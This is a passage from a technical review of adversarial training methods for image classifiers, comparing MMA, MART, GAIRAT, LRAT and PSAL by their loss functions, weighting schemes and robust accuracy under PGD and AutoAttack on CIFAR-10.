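Ding and colleagues also tracked the distances of 500 training images from the decision boundary under L2 training. By the end, 37.8% were within 0.05 of the boundary after standard adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA. Their explanation is that when an image is closer to the boundary than the fixed limit, lowering the loss at the worst perturbation may not move the nearest part of the boundary. Another result fits this explanation: standard adversarial training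 with a limit of 24/255 produced a network that was only about 11% accurate even on clean images. When the limit instead rose gradually from zero to 24/255, clean accuracy was 58.4%.

MMA lost its lead at 8/255 under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 41.4% for the network with the largest $d_{\max}$, down from 47.2%, while an adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. The targeted attacks exposed the weakness. Untargeted DLR left the MMA network at 50.3%, but targeted DLR reduced it to 41.7%. The black-box Square Attack left it at 55.5%, so that attack alone would have missed the weakness. Ding and colleagues' own gradient-free check, on 100 images, had found nothing that PGD missed.

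MMA's other results fell much less under AutoAttack. With an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed at about 66%. On MNIST it fell by only about one point, to 91.4%, still almost three points above Mądry and colleagues' network. The trade-off in the table was measured only with PGD, and nobody appears to have rerun the comparison of stopping distances under AutoAttack.

### Leaving some examples unperturbed

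Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much correct examples contribute to robustness. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, limiting perturbations to 8/255. The network classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They then selected the 13% it got wrong and an equal number it got right, and retrained the same network several times, treating one group differently each time.

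Training on the misclassified group without perturbing it drastically reduced the network's final robustness against 20 steps of PGD. Doing the same with the correct group reduced robustness only slightly. This is weak support for stopping on correct examples, because the correct group held only about a seventh of all the correctly classified images. The network still trained on perturbed versions of the rest, which could make up for the missing ones. The misclassified group contained every misclassified image, so there were no others to make up for it. The unperturbed images also kept an ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the experiment tested the effect of ending perturbation rather than ending the penalty.

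Another part of the experiment suggests that correct examples do matter. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with the weaker FGSM for one group at a time. The network's robustness hardly changed when they did this for the misclassified examples, but tended to fall when they did it for the correct ones. A correct example therefore seems to need a strong attack to be useful in training, whereas a misclassified one is already on the wrong side of the boundary.

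The results also point to a possible weakness in MMA, which trains on misclassified images without perturbing them. But MMA updates its list of misclassified images during training, so it perturbs an image as soon as the network classifies it correctly, whereas the group in the experiment was fixed throughout.

Wang and colleagues built a method on these findings, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART). For a clean image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, the loss is

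$$L_{MART} = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Bigl(1 - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x')\Bigr) + \lambda\,\bigl(1 - p_y(x)\bigr)\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\bigr)$$

The first term is cross-entropy, and the second penalises the strongest wrong class. The last term penalises differences between the network's predictions for the two images, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Its weight, $1 - p_y(x)$, is 0.9 when the true class has a probability of 0.1 and 0.01 when that probability is 0.99. Only this term is weighted down on confident examples, while the other two keep their full weight for every image and never reach zero.

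These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent. The Carlini-Wagner column uses PGD to maximise that attack's loss.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.44 | 47.55 | 45.98 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ 12/255 | 84.76 | 48.33 | 45.77 |
| TRADES | 82.90 | 50.25 | 48.29 |
| MART | 83.07 | 55.57 | 54.87 |

MART gained nearly nine points over standard training under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but about four on a wider network (54.6% against 50.7%). Removing the weight $1 - p_y(x)$ from the loss made the network less robust, so concentrating the extra term on uncertain examples helped. Wang and colleagues did not test MART with AutoAttack, which came out the same year. The fall in MMA's figures is a reason for caution about the exact size of MART's gain.

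### Down-weighting examples that are already safe

Zhang and colleagues went further and reduced the entire loss on examples far from the boundary. They argue that a network has limited capacity, and that fitting the neighbourhood of every image uses much of it. As training proceeds, more images become safe, and these may outweigh the few that are still vulnerable. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) cite an example of uneven protection in which an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 59% accurate on attacked ships but 17% on attacked cats.

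Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps it survives. If an image is still correct at $\kappa$ of the $K$ steps, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\bigl(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\bigr)}{2}$$

With ten attack steps and $\lambda = -1$, GAIRAT gives an image that the network misclassifies from the start a weight of 0.9997. An image that survives five steps gets 0.12, and one that survives all ten gets 0.000006. GAIRAT then rescales the weights to average one. It therefore nearly stops training on an example once the example withstands the attack, but restores the weight if the example becomes vulnerable again.

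Zhang and colleagues compare this to a support vector machine, where only the examples near the boundary determine its position. They say adversarial training needs explicit weights because it trains the network to avoid large losses, which makes the size of the loss a poor guide to which examples matter.

The reported gain was large. A wide network had a robust accuracy of 57.8% under 20 steps of PGD at the best point in training, compared with 52.0% for standard adversarial training. At the end of training, the figures were 53.8% and 46.7%.

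Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the logits by ten before computing the attack's cross-entropy. This lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under attack at the end of training from 53.8% to 43.9%, below the 46.7% for standard training. The same scaling made the attack on the standard network weaker. The GAIRAT network's logits were evidently too close together for an ordinary cross-entropy attack to work well, which is a general problem with low-confidence networks. Running PGD for 200 steps had not exposed the weakness, which Hitaj and colleagues attribute to subtle gradient masking.

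Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, retrained the method and tested it with other attacks. About four-fifths of the training images had weights below 0.2. Their own method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), trains against several attacks. When the weights on an image's perturbed versions are low, LRAT adds a loss on the clean image, so every image still contributes to training. The table gives accuracies in percent.

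| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 82.9 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 81.0 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 32.6 |
| ResNet-18 | LRAT | 82.8 | 53.0 | 50.5 | 48.6 |
| Wide network | Standard | 83.4 | 53.1 | 52.3 | 46.2 |
| Wide network | GAIRAT | 82.1 | 62.7 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Wide network | LRAT | 83.0 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 46.1 |

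On the ResNet-18, GAIRAT was five points ahead of standard training under PGD and 16 points behind under AutoAttack. That deficit is some of the best evidence that neglecting correct examples makes a classifier more vulnerable, because gradient masking can make a network look more robust than it is, but not less. On the wide network the deficit was under two points. (The paper gives the same figure there for two different attacks, down to the standard deviation, so one entry may be a copying error.)

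Gao, Liu and colleagues explain the deficit by showing that the fifth of training images most vulnerable to PGD had little overlap with the fifth most vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack. An image that survives ten steps of PGD may therefore be close to the boundary in a direction that PGD did not search, in which case GAIRAT stops working on it too soon. A better estimate of distance to the boundary might remove much of the harm, so the result is stronger evidence against stopping on a weak test of safety than against stopping in general.

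LRAT removed the harm but gave no benefit over standard training under AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues likewise found that GAIRAT and a related method, which weights examples by the gap between the true class's probability and its closest rival's, did well under FGSM and PGD but poorly under stronger attacks. Their replacement gives more weight to images that have a low true-class probability and whose predictions change a lot under attack, and it adds a constant to keep every weight above a minimum. They report better results than both earlier methods under white-box and black-box attacks. MART, LRAT and this method all emphasise vulnerable examples while still training on the others, which suggests that this is safer than giving the others near-zero weights.

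Zhang and colleagues also present reweighting as a fix for robust overfitting, which they attribute to the growing number of safe images. Their results on a wide network only weakly support this. Between the best point and the end of training, robust accuracy under PGD fell by 5.2 points with standard training and by 4.1 points with GAIRAT. Robey and colleagues removed the overfitting without reweighting, by changing the attacker's loss. If Robey and colleagues are right about the cause, robust overfitting is no reason to stop training on safe examples.

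### Losses with a guarantee

Another way to choose a loss is on theoretical grounds. A defender wants to minimize the adversarial error, which is 1 for an example if any perturbation within the limit produces a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. As with the ordinary 0-1 loss, gradient training needs a substitute, such as cross-entropy at the worst perturbation. A substitute is "consistent" for a family of models if minimizing it also minimizes the adversarial error.

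*Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier proof that convex losses, including cross-entropy and the hinge loss, never have this property when evaluated at the worst perturbation, even with two classes.

To see what goes wrong, suppose an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, and the network has a single output whose sign gives the answer. One network outputs 1 everywhere near this input. Another varies between −0.001 and 0.001, so an attacker can always get either answer. The bounded loss in the table is a hinge loss with a margin of 1, capped at 1. Each loss is an average over the two labels at the worst perturbation.

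| Output near the input | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss | Bounded loss | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 0.813 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Between −0.001 and 0.001 | 0.694 | 1.001 | 1 | 100% |

No network can have a hinge loss below 1 or an adversarial error below 50% here. The wobbling network's hinge loss is close to 1 and approaches it as the wobble shrinks, yet its adversarial error stays at 100%. Its cross-entropy is even lower than the steady network's. Both losses keep growing as a mistake becomes more confident, so staying near zero gives a loss at least as low as committing to an answer. The bounded loss penalizes every mistake equally and is much lower for the steady network.

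The hinge loss and the bounded loss have exactly the same zero-loss region, so that region can't explain why only the bounded loss has the guarantee. The guarantee depends on the bounded loss's cap on the penalty for mistakes. But all the bounded losses that Awasthi and colleagues analyse also fall to zero at a set margin, so their theorem doesn't show that a loss could have the guarantee without a zero-loss region.

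Their positive result requires that, for every input, the family contain a model that ranks the classes in the same order throughout the attacker's region, with a gap of at least $\rho$ between any two scores. Linear models and common neural networks satisfy this for a suitable $\rho$. The excess adversarial error is then at most the excess bounded loss plus a correction, which is zero in some cases, such as when a model in the family can reach zero adversarial error and the loss meets a further condition.

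The negative result has limited practical relevance because it applies only to data on which no network can be perfectly robust, like the ambiguous input above. If a network can bring the worst-case hinge loss with a margin of 1 to zero, its adversarial error must also be zero, because the loss is at least 1 on any example where the adversarial error is 1. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in benchmark image datasets are well separated, and Awasthi and colleagues themselves note that networks can reach 100% adversarial accuracy when they also train on the test images.

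### Training with a smooth upper bound

The bounded loss is hard to train on, because it is flat for every wrong prediction as well as for every safely correct one. Awasthi and colleagues therefore train on a smoother loss that is never below it. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the list of the true class's leads over each wrong class. Their principled smooth adversarial loss (PSAL) is

$$L_{PSAL} = \sum_{j \neq y} \Phi\bigl(z_y(x) - z_j(x)\bigr) \;+\; \nu \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \bigl\lVert \Delta(x+\delta) - \Delta(x) \bigr\rVert_2$$

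The first part rewards a large lead on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the leads that an attacker can cause. In the experiments, $\Phi$ was a logistic or an exponential function, neither of which ever reaches zero, so the loss that Awasthi and colleagues used in practice never stops training on a correct example. It limits logit inflation in another way, since multiplying the logits by five lowers the first part but makes the second part five times as large. (The experiments used the square of the second part's length, which grows 25-fold.)

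Awasthi and colleagues compared PSAL with a well-tuned version of TRADES on the same networks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, PSAL reached 86.6% clean accuracy, compared with 85.3% for TRADES, and 57.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 57.1%. Across five combinations of network and dataset, which also included CIFAR-100 and SVHN, PSAL gained 1.3 to 1.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 to 0.7 in robust accuracy. The robust gains were 1.1 to 2.7 points under a weaker attack, 40 steps of PGD on the logit difference, so most of that advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. The smallest robust gain, on SVHN, is about the size of the variation between training runs. Mao, Mohri and Zhong applied the same approach to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, and also report higher clean and robust accuracy than the best earlier method.

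Awasthi and colleagues prove that TRADES isn't consistent, even in a simple linear problem where perfect robustness is possible. TRADES still came within a point of PSAL in every AutoAttack comparison, so consistency seems to make little difference to robust accuracy at this scale. Both methods keep penalising correct predictions, so their results don't show how a loss that stops doing so would compare. To test that, one could train one network with a hinge loss and another with cross-entropy, both against an attacker that maximises the logit difference, and run AutoAttack on both.
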